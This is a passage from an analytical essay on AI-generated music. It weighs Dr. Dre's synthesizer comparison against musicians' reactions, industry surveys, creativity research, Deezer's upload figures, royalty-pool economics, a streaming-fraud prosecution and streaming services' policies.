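Pete Rock, a hip-hop producer known for his work with a sampling drum machine, was equally hostile that spring. AllHipHop's *Pete Rock Echoes Drake's Sentiments On AI* quotes him calling AI "mad disrespectful" and saying it has "no real soul or feeling". He also thought its makers had turned to it because they couldn't beat Black culture. People once said that the kind of equipment he used lacked soul too, but his remark about Black culture raises a newer objection about who profits from whose music.

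Dre's comparison works best against Jack Antonoff, the American producer and songwriter. Tom's Guide quotes an Instagram post in which he called making music "a holy process" and accused people of looking for new ways to "fake making art". Critics of the drum machine also thought it was a way of faking music, and most listeners eventually stopped caring. Antonoff would need to explain why a generated string part is fake and a programmed drum part isn't. He could say the difference is how much the person decided, but then his objection wouldn't cover every use of AI.

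Few working producers seem to have answered Dre directly. On the day of the interview, the engineer Alex Tumay posted that AI is "spoon fed regurgitation" and "the end of new". He was answering another producer, Rick Rubin, who had suggested that using AI is "punk rock", but The Needle Drop included the post in its story about Dre. The same idea annoyed Drew Daniel of the electronic duo Matmos, who wrote that old people use "punk rock" as a meaningless compliment for whatever they are selling.

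### What a motive can and can't show

Dre and his critics both speculated about people's motives, which doesn't show whether AI resembles a drum machine. Dre said that some people "are afraid of learning new things". Brian Zisook, who co-founded the streaming service Audiomack, wrote that AI's defenders were "all reading from the EXACT SAME SCRIPT", according to Okayplayer. Tumay thought truth couldn't be the reason anyone would call AI punk, and wondered what the reason was. Stereogum described Dre as "another mega-rich music mogul" and joked that he would presumably never release the music he is making with AI.

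Suppose a session singer opposes voice cloning because she is afraid of losing work, and she says that a company trained a model on her recordings without asking. Her fear gives her a motive, but anyone with access to the company's files could check whether it used her recordings. Neither her fear nor her singing ability affects whether it did.

Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word. If Suno's chief executive estimates how many producers secretly use his product, his financial interest is a reason to discount the estimate, because outsiders can't check it. Dre's enthusiasm also rests partly on his word, since he told the Times only briefly what he does with AI and didn't name a record he had made with it. But his comparison with the synthesizer is an argument, which people can assess without knowing anything about his finances.

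Lack of talent is an even weaker reason to dismiss an objection than fear. A company looking for cheap background music will replace an average composer before it replaces Dr. Dre, so the average composer has more reason to see a threat and may notice it sooner. If Dre's observation about critics were true, it might only show that AI threatens less distinctive musicians most, and it would not show that they are imagining the threat.

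### Musicians who use AI or welcome it

Timbaland, who produced hits for Missy Elliott and Justin Timberlake, uses song generators more openly than almost any other famous producer. By 2024 he was spending ten hours a day on Suno, according to MusicRadar's *This is not something to be afraid of*. He uses its Covers feature, which reworks existing audio, and called Suno a tool "to turn your music into something that you've never heard". He became an official partner of Suno in October 2024 and advises the company, so he also has a commercial interest in it.

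In June 2025, Timbaland launched a company, Stage Zero, and an AI-generated singer called TaTa. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Timbaland launches AI music company Stage Zero, with first AI artist, TaTa*, he uploads a conventional demo, and Suno reworks it with lyrics that people wrote. TaTa's voice came from a Suno result he liked. The company calls TaTa "a living, learning, autonomous music artist". The method sounds much more like a producer using a tool than the advertising does, and it is hard to defend AI as a tool while advertising it as an autonomous artist. Rolling Stone India's *Timbaland’s New Artist Is Young, Photogenic — and Not Human* adds that he had been thinking about the venture since he began using Suno and was waiting for everything else to catch up.

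Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime engineer, pleaded with Timbaland on Instagram to stop. "Human expression can never be reduced to this," he wrote, according to Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025). In an exchange printed in AllHipHop's *Timbaland Changes His Tune As Backlash Over AI Artist Intensifies*, Young Guru said that somebody had to sit down and create Bugs Bunny. Timbaland answered that AI tools don't work by themselves either and that users have to learn them. This is the best part of Dre's case, and Timbaland's long hours on Suno give it some support. But Young Guru then asked whether it was all right to steal the work of everyone who starts from a blank page, and learning to use the tool doesn't answer that.

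Timbaland, whom Iovine named to the Times as a fellow user, is also an awkward example for Dre. Catlin (2026) reports in *Dr. Dre Is Using AI To Make Music* that Timbaland told fans in November 2025, "I understand the fear," and said AI "probably impacts me the most." He planned to adapt, and added that he most loves the process of creation, not the end result. Bangalter gave nearly the same reason for not using AI.

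David Guetta, the French DJ and producer, made Dre's comparison three years earlier and argued it better. MusicRadar reported that at the 2023 Brit Awards he likened AI to the sampler and the TR-909, a Roland drum machine, and said that "every new music style comes from a new technology". House and techno are good examples, as is rock, which depended on the electric guitar. But such styles usually came from people using a machine in ways its maker hadn't planned, and it isn't clear how a system trained to produce likely music will help with that. Nobody has yet named a major style that began with song generators.

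Guetta thinks AI will never have taste, so he isn't afraid of it. In MusicRadar's *I don't see this as a threat*, he says that a person with terrible taste will still make terrible music with AI, and that AI "is just going to do what we do". But taste protects people whom audiences already know for it more than it protects people whose job is to play what someone else wants.

Grimes, the Canadian singer and producer, has gone further than most musicians by offering her own voice. In 2023 she released Elf.Tech, software that lets anyone sing in an imitation of her voice, provided she gets half the royalties from the recording. According to Herrera, she reasoned that cloning was already happening, and she found sharing her voice freeing. In June 2026 she still welcomed AI-generated music but said people must keep a central role in it. Her offer addresses Ice Cube's objection about payment,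 at least for her own voice. She can experiment like this partly because listeners who hear the clone already know whose voice it is.

"If someone wants to make music by AI, go ahead," Mick Jagger told Billboard in July 2026, but "you have to have your own input and your own thoughts". In the longer answer printed in Stereogum's *Mick Jagger Talks Olivia Rodrigo, AI Music* (2026), he objects to people generating songs from scratch in the style of the Rolling Stones, and thinks nobody creative would do it. Jagger therefore sees a lack of creativity in some people who use AI, whereas Dre sees it in those who reject it.

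Jagger seems to mean that the user must add something. He can't mean that music must be free of influence, since the Stones began by playing American blues. If Dre does upload his own playing, his practice would probably meet Jagger's standard, but a typed request for "a Rolling Stones song" would not. According to The Next Web's *Mick Jagger says AI is fine for musicians*, Jagger thinks AI can "unstick" a blocked writer, but it gave him "such rubbish" when he asked for help naming an album. The band has gone further with video, using AI to put its members' faces from around 1968 on actors.

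Keith Richards doesn't doubt that AI can copy simple songs, but he asks "so what?" and would rather hear something original.

### Surveys of musicians

Estimates of how many musicians use AI range from about a third to nearly nine in ten, and every large recent survey comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject. The highest figure is from Rowland's *New Survey Reveals How 87% of Artists Really Use AI* (2025), written for LANDR, which sells AI music tools. The lowest is from *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025) by Tracklib, which sells samples of human recordings that compete with AI-generated ones.

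The app company Moises and the research group Water & Music also surveyed musicians in late 2025 for *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026). About 80 percent of the respondents came through Moises's users and followers. The magazine Sound On Sound ran another survey for Sonarworks, which makes studio software and has recently launched an AI voice product. In *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, Inglis is confident that the results are representative because over 70 percent of respondents are professionals with more than a decade's experience. That makes the sample valuable, but people who choose to answer a survey about AI may still differ from those who don't.

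| Survey | Respondents | What the company sells | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR (Rowland) | Over 1,200 music makers | AI music tools and distribution | 87% |
| Sonarworks (Inglis) | Almost 1,200, mostly professionals | Studio software, an AI voice product | About 70%, most of them occasionally |
| Moises and Water & Music | 1,525 musicians | An AI app for musicians | 67% in the past year |
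| Tracklib | 1,734 producers | Samples of human recordings | 32% |

The results fit the companies' interests, but that could happen without any cheating. Each company found it easiest to reach its own customers, and the companies asked different questions. LANDR counted AI used for promotion as well as for making music. Tracklib asked about current use, so someone who tried a program once last spring might answer no to Tracklib but yes to Moises.

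The surveys agree much more closely on what musicians use AI for. Moises found that 71 percent of the AI users it surveyed had separated stems, which is unsurprising because the company is best known for that, but Tracklib has the opposite interest and found 75 percent. Mixing and mastering, the final adjustment of a recording's sound, are also common uses. Only 24 percent of the AI users in Moises's survey, or about 16 percent of all respondents, had generated a full song from text. In Tracklib's survey, 6 percent of producers used fully generative tools.

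A musician who says "I use AI" usually means something closer to ordinary studio software than to a song generator. Attitudes also depend on the type of use. In Tracklib's survey, 57 percent favoured assistive uses such as stem separation, and 82 percent opposed generating full songs from text. Dre put everyone who was "against AI" in one group, but many of them would accept the more limited uses that his brief remark about AI could include.

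Many people who use AI also worry about it. In the Moises survey, 58 percent of AI users were concerned about authenticity and artistic integrity, 55 percent about copyright and licensing, and 37 percent (roughly 370 musicians) about people losing jobs.

The Sonarworks figures support the same conclusion. About 70 percent of respondents used AI at least occasionally, and about 40 percent felt negative or very negative about it. At least 10 percent of the sample, or roughly 120 people, must therefore belong to both groups, and the real number is probably higher.

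The Moises data also allow a rough test of the looser version of Dre's claim, that critics are mostly less able. If he were right, hobbyists should worry more than professionals. Among professionals who use AI, 38 percent worried about job losses and 60 percent about authenticity, compared with 34 and 57 percent of other AI users. With only about 360 people in each group, differences that small could easily be chance. Professionals were, however, much more likely to use AI (78 percent, compared with 60 percent). Earning money from music isn't the same as talent, but there is no sign here that less accomplished musicians worry more.

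They do give some support to Dre's view of AI as a practical studio tool. Professionals are not avoiding AI, and those who use it are more likely than hobbyists to plan to use it more.

**Fear of learning.** Moises asked people who don't use AI why they don't. The most common reasons were authenticity, at 30 percent, and lack of interest, at 26 percent, followed by copyright, cost and quality. Difficulty was not among the top five. Among users, only 7 percent of professionals and 11 percent of hobbyists complained that the tools were complex. In Tracklib's survey, 81 percent of non-users gave creative reasons for not using AI.

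Around two-fifths of Sonarworks's survey respondents said that producers need to learn to master AI tools, and almost a third thought coding was important for music production. Only a fifth felt positive about AI, so quite a few must think producers should learn it without liking it much themselves. People who are afraid of learning something may not admit it to a survey, or to themselves.

### How many producers hide their use

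Dre is right that some producers hide their use of AI, though nobody knows how many. The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"* summarises Rolling Stone's interviews with songwriters and producers on the subject. Young Guru, an engineer and critic of AI, estimated that "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop now uses AI-generated imitations of old soul records. He isn't trying to promote AI, but his estimate is still one person's guess.

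The comparison with Ozempic, the weight-loss drug, comes from Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman. He said people had described Suno to him as a drug that everybody is on and nobody wants to talk about. MusicRadar's *We're the Ozempic of the music industry* reports the remark, from an interview in which he also declined to give specifics about Suno's training data. Suno benefits if musicians believe that all their rivals use it.

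Survey results seem to conflict on whether musicians conceal their use of AI. In an earlier poll by Pirate, a chain of rehearsal and recording studios, over half of 1,141 musicians in Britain, the United States and Germany said they would conceal it, according to Sound On Sound's *Pirate reveal AI in music survey results*. In April 2025, Bova (2025), in *You Are Somehow a Villain If You Use It*, interviewed Sonarworks's chief executive under a headline about producers secretly using AI. But in Sonarworks's 2026 survey results, only 6 percent of producers preferred to conceal it deliberately.

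Much of the disagreement probably comes from different ideas of what counts as hiding AI use. Sonarworks's respondents could choose "situational disclosure", meaning that they would acknowledge AI if somebody asked. A producer who gives that answer isn't lying, but listeners won't find out unless they ask. Iovine would surely call him a closet AI producer. The 6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI goes unmentioned.

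Tracklib found that 83 percent of producers support mandatory disclosure. Most of these supporters don't use AI, so they would have nothing to disclose. But even if all 68 percent of producers who don't use AI support the rule, the other 15 percent must be users, which is nearly half of the AI users in the survey. Dre's claim that "they just don't want to admit it" can't be true of all AI users, unless those who support the rule are willing to admit it only if everyone else has to.

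The singer Teddy Swims received heavy criticism for saying openly that he used AI, which gives others an obvious reason to keep quiet about using it. A producer might stay silent because the stigma is unfair, or because he expects listeners would value the record less if they knew, and listeners could be entitled to care about that. Such criticism therefore doesn't show that hidden use is harmless or that critics are hypocrites.

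Michelle Lewis, who has written songs for Cher and co-founded an advocacy group for songwriters, told Rolling Stone that songwriters privately call AI "kind of awesome" because they can finish a demo alone without sharing the copyright or paying a producer. She also called the children's animation market, where she works, "low-hanging fruit" for AI. Part of what songwriters like about AI is also a threat, since the copyright shares and fees they keep would otherwise go to co-writers and producers.

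### Whether gifted people make better records with AI

Iovine's claim that gifted people will make better records with AI is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody appears to have tested it properly, which would require having accomplished producers each make some songs with AI and some without, then playing the songs to listeners who didn't know which were which.

In the best-known experiment on a similar question, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, 2024). Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from an AI system, and some could request up to five. Before writing, everyone took a word test meant to measure creativity. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

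When writers could use up to five AI ideas, their stories' average ratings rose by about 8 percent for novelty and 9 percent for usefulness, which included whether a publisher could develop the story. The less creative writers, as judged by the word test, gained the most, and the most creative gained little or nothing. The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike.

The people AI helped were those who had trouble creating, so they had the most reason to welcome it. This counts against Iovine's claim and does not fit easily with Dre's. The results also partly support Tumay's fear about "the end of new", since each writer's story could improve while the whole collection became less varied.

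But writing an eight-sentence story is different from making a record. The writers weren't professionals, and a word test is a crude measure of talent. They also received the suggested plots before they had written anything, whereas Dre says he gives AI something he has already made. A gifted producer may gain more from hearing five versions of his own track than a gifted writer gains from five suggested plots, because he can recognise the one good bar in them.

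Research on visual artists is more encouraging for Iovine. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee (2024) studied more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. After artists adopted image generators, their output rose by about 25 percent, and the chance that a viewer would mark a work as a favourite rose by about 50 percent. The subject matter of the average work became less novel, but that of the most novel works became more so. We would expect this if good artists used AI to explore further and everyone else used it to produce more of the same. However, the artists chose whether to adopt AI, so those who did may have been improving anyway.

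*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creative tasks than people without it. This means the average person with AI would beat about 61 percent of people without it, compared with 50 percent if AI had no effect. AI use also reduced variety by 0.86 standard deviations, a much larger effect. Most of these studies used writing or brainstorming tasks, so they can only suggest what might happen in a music studio.

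Experiments in music have mostly tested beginners and asked how they felt. Ryan Louie and colleagues had 21 novices compose short pieces with an AI system (*Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, 2020). The novices felt more in control, and felt more ownership of the result, when they had extra controls such as sliders for making the music happier or more surprising. This finding is useful for designing music software, but it doesn't show whether AI would improve a record by an experienced producer like Dre.

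Of the musicians in the Moises survey who use AI, 30 percent said it had improved their production quality, 29 percent said they had finished more tracks, and 29 percent said it had got them past a creative block. They were judging their own music, and even so most didn't claim an improvement in quality. The Decoder reports that when a star asked for songs, Lauren Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne, gave her lyrics and chords to an AI system. She sent back a polished demo almost at once, and the star wanted to record it. AI clearly made Christy faster, but it is less clear that it made the song better, since she had already written the lyrics and chords.

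Secrecy makes Iovine's claim harder to check. If the best producers use AI and don't say so, some excellent AI-assisted records may already be on the charts without being recognised as evidence for it, and the records known to use AI would be a poor sample. Tyga was open about the AI-generated synthesizer parts on *$tarface*, and the album got weak reviews, but it might have got them without those parts too.

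## How AI-generated tracks affect musicians' pay

Musicians can lose money to AI no matter how talented they are. Listeners may play generated songs instead of theirs, and a company may generate a jingle instead of paying a musician to write one. Generated tracks can even reduce what musicians earn from fans who never play those tracks, because a streaming service pays everyone from the same pot of money. Dr. Dre's remark about people who "have trouble creating" doesn't address any of these losses.

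### What Deezer has counted

Most of the public figures on AI-generated tracks come from the French streaming service Deezer, which has checked new tracks with its own detection software since January 2025. Deezer also sells this software to other companies, so it could gain customers if the figures cause alarm. The figures are still the best record of how fast the uploads grew.

The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) puts the AI share of new tracks in January 2025 at roughly 10 percent, or about 10,000 a day. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts the daily number nine times higher in June 2026.

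| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | about 28% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | about 39% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

The September figure comes from The Needle Drop's *AI-generated country song tops Billboard chart*, and the April one from Ingham's *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (2026). The Next Web reported that AI made up more than half of all June uploads, but Deezer claimed this only for the busiest days. The trend extends to Apple Music, whose executives say more than a third of uploads are now fully AI-generated.

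Deezer says these tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of all plays. It judged up to 85 percent of those plays fraudulent in 2025, compared with about 8 percent across its whole catalogue. Streaming fraud means playing tracks with bots or paid accounts to collect royalties. Deezer (2026) explained in January that the fraudulent share varied "depending on the month", so the average for the year was presumably below 85 percent.

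These figures also imply that most fake plays on Deezer don't go to AI tracks. If AI tracks got 3 percent of plays and 85 percent of those were fake, fake AI plays made up about 2.6 percent of all plays, or a third of the 8 percent that Deezer judged fraudulent. If AI tracks got only 1 percent of plays, they accounted for about a tenth of the fraud. The remaining fake plays went to music that was made by people or misclassified as human-made.

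One of Deezer's totals is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer detected over 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer had reported 13.4 million for 2025, which leaves about 28.6 million for the next eight months, or nearly 118,000 a day. That is well above the reported peak of 90,000 a day, so the total may include older tracks that Deezer found when it rechecked its catalogue.

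Deezer's detector seems to be good. Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* and found that only versions of Deezer's were accurate. They also found that compressing a file or shifting its pitch could make it fail, so some uploaders may go uncounted. Deezer counts only fully AI-generated music, so a Dre record with one generated string part would presumably not appear in any of these figures.

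### How the royalty pool works

A streaming service puts part of its income into a royalty pool, which it usually divides among rights holders according to their share of all plays. A subscriber who plays only one band all month still pays mostly for other artists' music, because the service combines his money with everyone else's before dividing it.

In a hypothetical pool of €100 million and 10 billion plays, each play would earn one cent. (Real services usually pay less.) If AI tracks got 2 percent of the plays, or 200 million, and 85 percent of those were fake, there would be 170 million fake plays.

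| | Fake plays of AI tracks | Real plays of AI tracks | All other music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service pays for every play | €1,700,000 | €300,000 | €98,000,000 |
| Service removes the fake plays | €0 | about €305,000 | about €99,695,000 |

If the service doesn't filter out fake plays, the AI tracks earn €2 million, including €1.7 million from fake plays. Once the service removes those plays, it divides the same €100 million among the remaining 9.83 billion, so each play earns slightly more. The 30 million real plays of AI tracks then earn about €305,000.

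In this example, fake plays reduce the earnings of a band with a million plays from €10,173 to €10,000. Few bands would notice a 1.7 percent loss, and none could trace it to anyone in particular. But it affects every musician in the pool, and they can't avoid it by making better records. The €305,000 is different because real people chose to hear those tracks.

Synthesizers had no comparable effect on record sales. When someone bought a Human League single in 1981, the sale did not lower the price of anyone else's record. The nearest equivalent was radio, where a synthesizer hit did take a share of other songwriters' money, because the societies that collect their royalties divided stations' fees partly by airplay. But each station had only 24 hours a day to fill and had people choosing the records, which limited how many songs could take a share.

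The pool had this weakness before song generators existed. In *A modest proposal*, published in dadadrummer, a musician points out that anyone who can generate more plays than their fans pay for takes a share of other artists' money. Five years earlier, he had written about click farms, which sell fake plays.

### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, of Cornelius, North Carolina, took more than $8 million by using bots to play his hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit over $8 million. On 6 October, a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) calls the case the department's first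 criminal case over AI-assisted streaming fraud.

Smith ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (WSOC TV, 2026) reports that the accounts made 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023. If all 10,000 were running that month, each made about 8,090 plays, or 270 a day. At a third of a cent per play, a plausible rate, each account would have drawn $27 from the royalty pool. Even if Smith had paid $10 a month for every account, he would have received nearly three times what he spent on them.

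He needed the AI mainly to avoid detection. Prosecutors told the court that he spread the plays over a huge catalogue because a service would notice if one unknown song suddenly had millions (The Washington Times, 2026). Spread over 200,000 songs, that month's plays come to about 400 each, which looks like a minor local band's audience. With 200 songs, each would have had 400,000.

With a synthesizer, he would still have had to record the 200,000 tracks himself or pay other people to do it. Wu and colleagues calculate that a song costs less than two cents with a yearly Suno or Udio subscription. At that price, 200,000 tracks would now cost under $4,000.

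In *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, Cooke (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for closer to four years. The music business still welcomed the eighteen-month sentence as a deterrent.

### Competition for listeners

Honest competition from AI music is still small. Wu and colleagues analysed data on nearly all of Spotify's catalogue, using Deezer's labels to identify AI tracks among about 40 million songs released since January 2024. About 93 percent of the AI tracks had few or no plays. According to Rareform Audio's *AI Music Slop*, which summarises the study's royalty estimates, AI music received 0.3 percent of Spotify's monthly payouts between January and May 2026.

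That fits Deezer's numbers quite well. If 85 percent of AI plays are fake, the real ones make up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all plays. The two sources aren't fully independent, because both rely on Deezer's detector. But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and Spotify doesn't, so Deezer's policy can't be the only reason AI tracks have so few listeners.

Since 2024, Spotify has paid nothing on recordings with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous year, as Nialler9's *Why 88% of Spotify songs didn’t make any revenue last year* explains. A million songs with one play each would therefore earn nothing there. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) argues that they are worth as much as one song with a million plays, but that is true only of a simple royalty pool.

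An uploader on Spotify therefore needs an occasional hit. Rareform Audio reports that 1,632 AI tracks, or 0.27 percent, earned more than $1,000 each. At that rate, an average track would earn at least $2.70, and generating it costs two cents. The true rate is probably much lower, because the percentage implies a total of only about 600,000 tracks, a small part of the AI music that Deezer has found. Even if average earnings were a tenth as high, 27 cents would cover the cost of generating the song, though the uploader also has to pay a distributor.

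Wu and colleagues found that the most prolific AI artists, fewer than 3 percent of the total, released more tracks than all the others combined but had profitable hits less than a third as often. Taking more care seems to make a profitable hit more likely, even with a song generator.

A few AI-generated acts have found listeners. "Walk My Walk", by an AI country singer called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025) credits Breaking Rust with over 2.3 million monthly listeners on Spotify and the song with over 3.6 million plays. However, the song topped the chart with few sales. Green's *Chart Success Without Artists* puts them at about 3,000 downloads, which would cost under $4,000 at $1.29 each.

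That month Billboard counted at least six songs on its charts that were by AI acts or made with generative AI, according to *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* (Moderelli, 2025). Mixmag Asia's *AI generated track hits number 1 US Billboard singles chart* reports that Xania Monet, an AI singer made with Suno, reached number 3 on Hot Gospel Songs. Monet has a record deal worth several million dollars, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). In 2026 IngaRose, an AI persona created by a South Carolina producer, topped the iTunes chart. The newsletter Generative AI Art (2026) warns that bulk purchases can lift a song up download charts even if few people stream it.

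The best evidence that people will choose such music comes from Sweden, where a song credited to a singer called Jacub topped Spotify's rankings. Streaming charts are harder to top by spending a few thousand dollars. *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts* (Milmo, 2026) reports that the official chart then excluded the song because AI had made parts of it. People also helped make it, though, so they presumably shared in the earnings.

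Synthesizer groups also took listeners from guitar bands and orchestras, but each group could make only an album or so a year, and the money went to other musicians. IngaRose's producer is a musician too, so one successful AI act looks much like one successful synthesizer act. Song generators would differ from synthesizers if they let a few people supply a large part of what everyone hears, which so far they don't.

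Some artists object to more direct competition. In March 2026, the R&B singer SZA complained about hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean just after Dean had broken through, and said Dean "can't even collect the streams". The songwriter should earn money from a cover, but the income from the recording goes to the uploader. AI can also imitate Dean's voice singing the song, whereas a synthesizer could only play the tune.

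Spotify's data also exclude listening on Suno itself. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay enthusiastic about AI, reports that Suno had over 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in yearly revenue by early 2026. Someone who spends an evening making songs for his friends isn't streaming anybody's album during that time. It is unknown how much of that time would otherwise have gone to Spotify, and some of it probably replaced television.

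### Lost commissions

Composers of advertising, library and background music are more at risk of losing work to AI-generated tracks than musicians who make albums. The buyer often wants a short, cheerful track quickly, and the audience doesn't know or care who made it. Even a very good composer can lose this work to a cheaper track that is good enough.

The synthesizer is a fair precedent for AI music in advertising, since producers of commercials were among the first big buyers of synthesizers. But somebody still had to write and play a synthesizer jingle, so some of the fee moved from an orchestra to a keyboard player. With a song generator, an employee of the advertising agency can type the request, and no musician has to be paid, apart from any share of what the AI company pays for its training data.

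Earnings data don't yet show general harm. Winsome Marketing's *Generative AI Hasn't Hurt Artists' Earnings* describes a Gallup analysis of American wages from 2017 to 2024, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. The analysis compared artistic occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Pay in the highly exposed occupations did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Music directors and composers were in the highly exposed group, with an exposure score of 0.7.

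This is reassuring about the period up to 2024, but it is weak evidence about song generators, because Suno and Udio only became widely available in early 2024 and the data barely cover them. The exposure scores are also a poor measure of what song generators can do. *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, apparently an account of the same research by its author, explains that the scores estimate how much of a job large language models, which mainly write text, could do or assist with. The average wage also leaves out any composer who has given up and found other work.

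*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) reports less comforting results for illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese site where people post drawings, many of them of characters from existing games and cartoons. Illustrators who drew characters that attracted more AI pictures cut their own uploads more. They also began drawing a wider range of characters and avoided the tags most common on AI pictures.

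Kim and colleagues measured uploads, not income, and many people draw on Pixiv for fun. Still, their finding is evidence that generated work can discourage people who make the same kind of thing by hand. No similar effect is visible yet in music as a whole. Ingham calculates from Deezer's figures that people delivered about 90,000 tracks a day in January 2025 and about 95,000 in April 2026. But library composers supply only a small part of that total, so their output could easily have fallen without noticeably changing it.

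### The CISAC forecast

Deezer warns in its press releases that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue is "at risk" by 2028. The forecast comes from a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy, in which Deezer took part. CISAC, the international federation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and composers, commissioned the study. It presented the results in *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) along with a call for lawmakers to protect creators, so it had a reason to prefer a large number.

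PMP Strategy took the roughly €10 billion the societies collected for music in 2023 and projected that it would grow to about €16 billion in 2028 if AI had no effect. It then estimated how much of each type of income AI would replace, such as up to 30 percent of digital income and 22 percent of income from television and radio. The combined loss is 24 percent of the projected total, or about €4 billion a year.

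The replacement rates matter most, and they are informed guesses. According to CISAC's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual*, they come from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts. The participants know the business well, but in 2024 they had hardly any losses to observe, and the societies were estimating the damage to their own members.

Subtracting the forecast loss of €4 billion from €16 billion leaves creators with €12 billion, a fifth more than in 2023 before adjusting for inflation. The forecast therefore doesn't mean that they will earn a quarter less than they do now. The study covers only creators whom the societies pay, mainly songwriters and composers. It leaves out musicians' session fees and what singers earn from recordings. The Next Web wrongly describes the forecast as a loss to "AI-music fraud", when it concerns buyers and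 listeners who choose AI music instead of human work.

So far, the study's streaming forecasts look much too high. It projected that AI tracks would take 5 percent of consumer streaming revenue in 2025 and about 18 percent in 2028. In early 2026, they received 0.3 percent of Spotify's payouts, less than a fifteenth of the share forecast for 2025. Spotify is only one service, but it is the largest, and listeners on the others would have to behave very differently to make up the gap. The study also assumed that the rules wouldn't change, but AI companies have since begun to buy licences, which could return some of the money.

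However, streaming accounts for only about €0.9 billion of the €4 billion. Most of the predicted loss comes from uses that Spotify's figures don't cover, such as social media videos, television soundtracks and music in shops. The study predicts that AI will take about 60 percent of music libraries' revenue by 2028, because their customers mostly want to save money. That prediction could be roughly right even if hardly anyone chooses to stream AI songs.

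### Iovine's "crappy music" and the difference in volume

Jimmy Iovine responded to the worry about bad AI music by saying that there is crappy music already. Streaming figures support him more than his critics might expect. According to Ingham, streaming services held about 253 million tracks at the end of 2025. That year, 55.3 million of them had no plays, and about 88 percent had fewer than 1,000. The share for AI tracks is only a little higher, at 93 percent.

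Synthesizers and drum machines helped create that surplus. People can deliver 90,000 tracks a day partly because cheap electronic instruments, and later software versions of them, let anyone record at home, and most of those songs would not have been released in 1975.

The number of tracks Deezer receives each day grew by about 70 percent in fifteen months, to roughly 170,000, and nearly all of the increase came from AI-generated tracks. In June 2026, 90,000 of these arrived each day. If they last three minutes each, playing one day's worth would take 4,500 hours, or more than six months without a break.

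The extra tracks hardly matter yet to most listeners, who never come across them, but they matter more to musicians. Smith's fraud depended on having more songs than anyone would check, so a large supply of unwanted music can take money from music people want to hear. An unknown singer also has to get a first song noticed among about 170,000 others that arrive the same day, up from about 100,000 in January 2025.

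Spotify may not share musicians' interest in slowing the growth of AI-generated tracks. Its co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told investors in April 2026 that a fast-growing catalogue is good for the company because it makes recommendations more important. Spotify has since announced a tool, licensed by Universal, that lets users make AI remixes and covers. Alex Norström, the other co-chief executive, expects one song to become as many as 100,000.

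## What streaming services do with AI-generated music

Most large streaming services still accept fully AI-generated tracks. They may label these tracks or keep them out of recommendations, but they mostly delete only those they connect with spam or fraud. But Tidal, a much smaller service than Spotify, announced on 24 November 2026 that it would delete all fully AI-generated music, starting on 9 December. Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* that the service was expected to delete 29 million tracks.

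Dr. Dre spoke of "AI" as one thing, but most of the services' rules treat AI-assisted and fully AI-generated music very differently. Whether the rules would affect him depends on how much of the AI's output he keeps.

### What people mean by slop

Slop is a disparaging word for AI output made in bulk with little care. In music, people use it for four different faults: the track is bad, it is one of far too many, it misleads listeners about who made it, or somebody is using it to steal royalties. A track can have any one of these faults without the others.

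According to DW, the AI-generated band The Velvet Sundown reached a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025 before it admitted to being a synthetic project. It had deceived people, but many of them evidently liked the songs, and it doesn't seem to have needed bots or a huge catalogue. A year later it released a cover of Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You" that 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* called "atrocious". The band was by then known to be AI-generated, and releasing a single bad cover is neither bulk production nor fraud.

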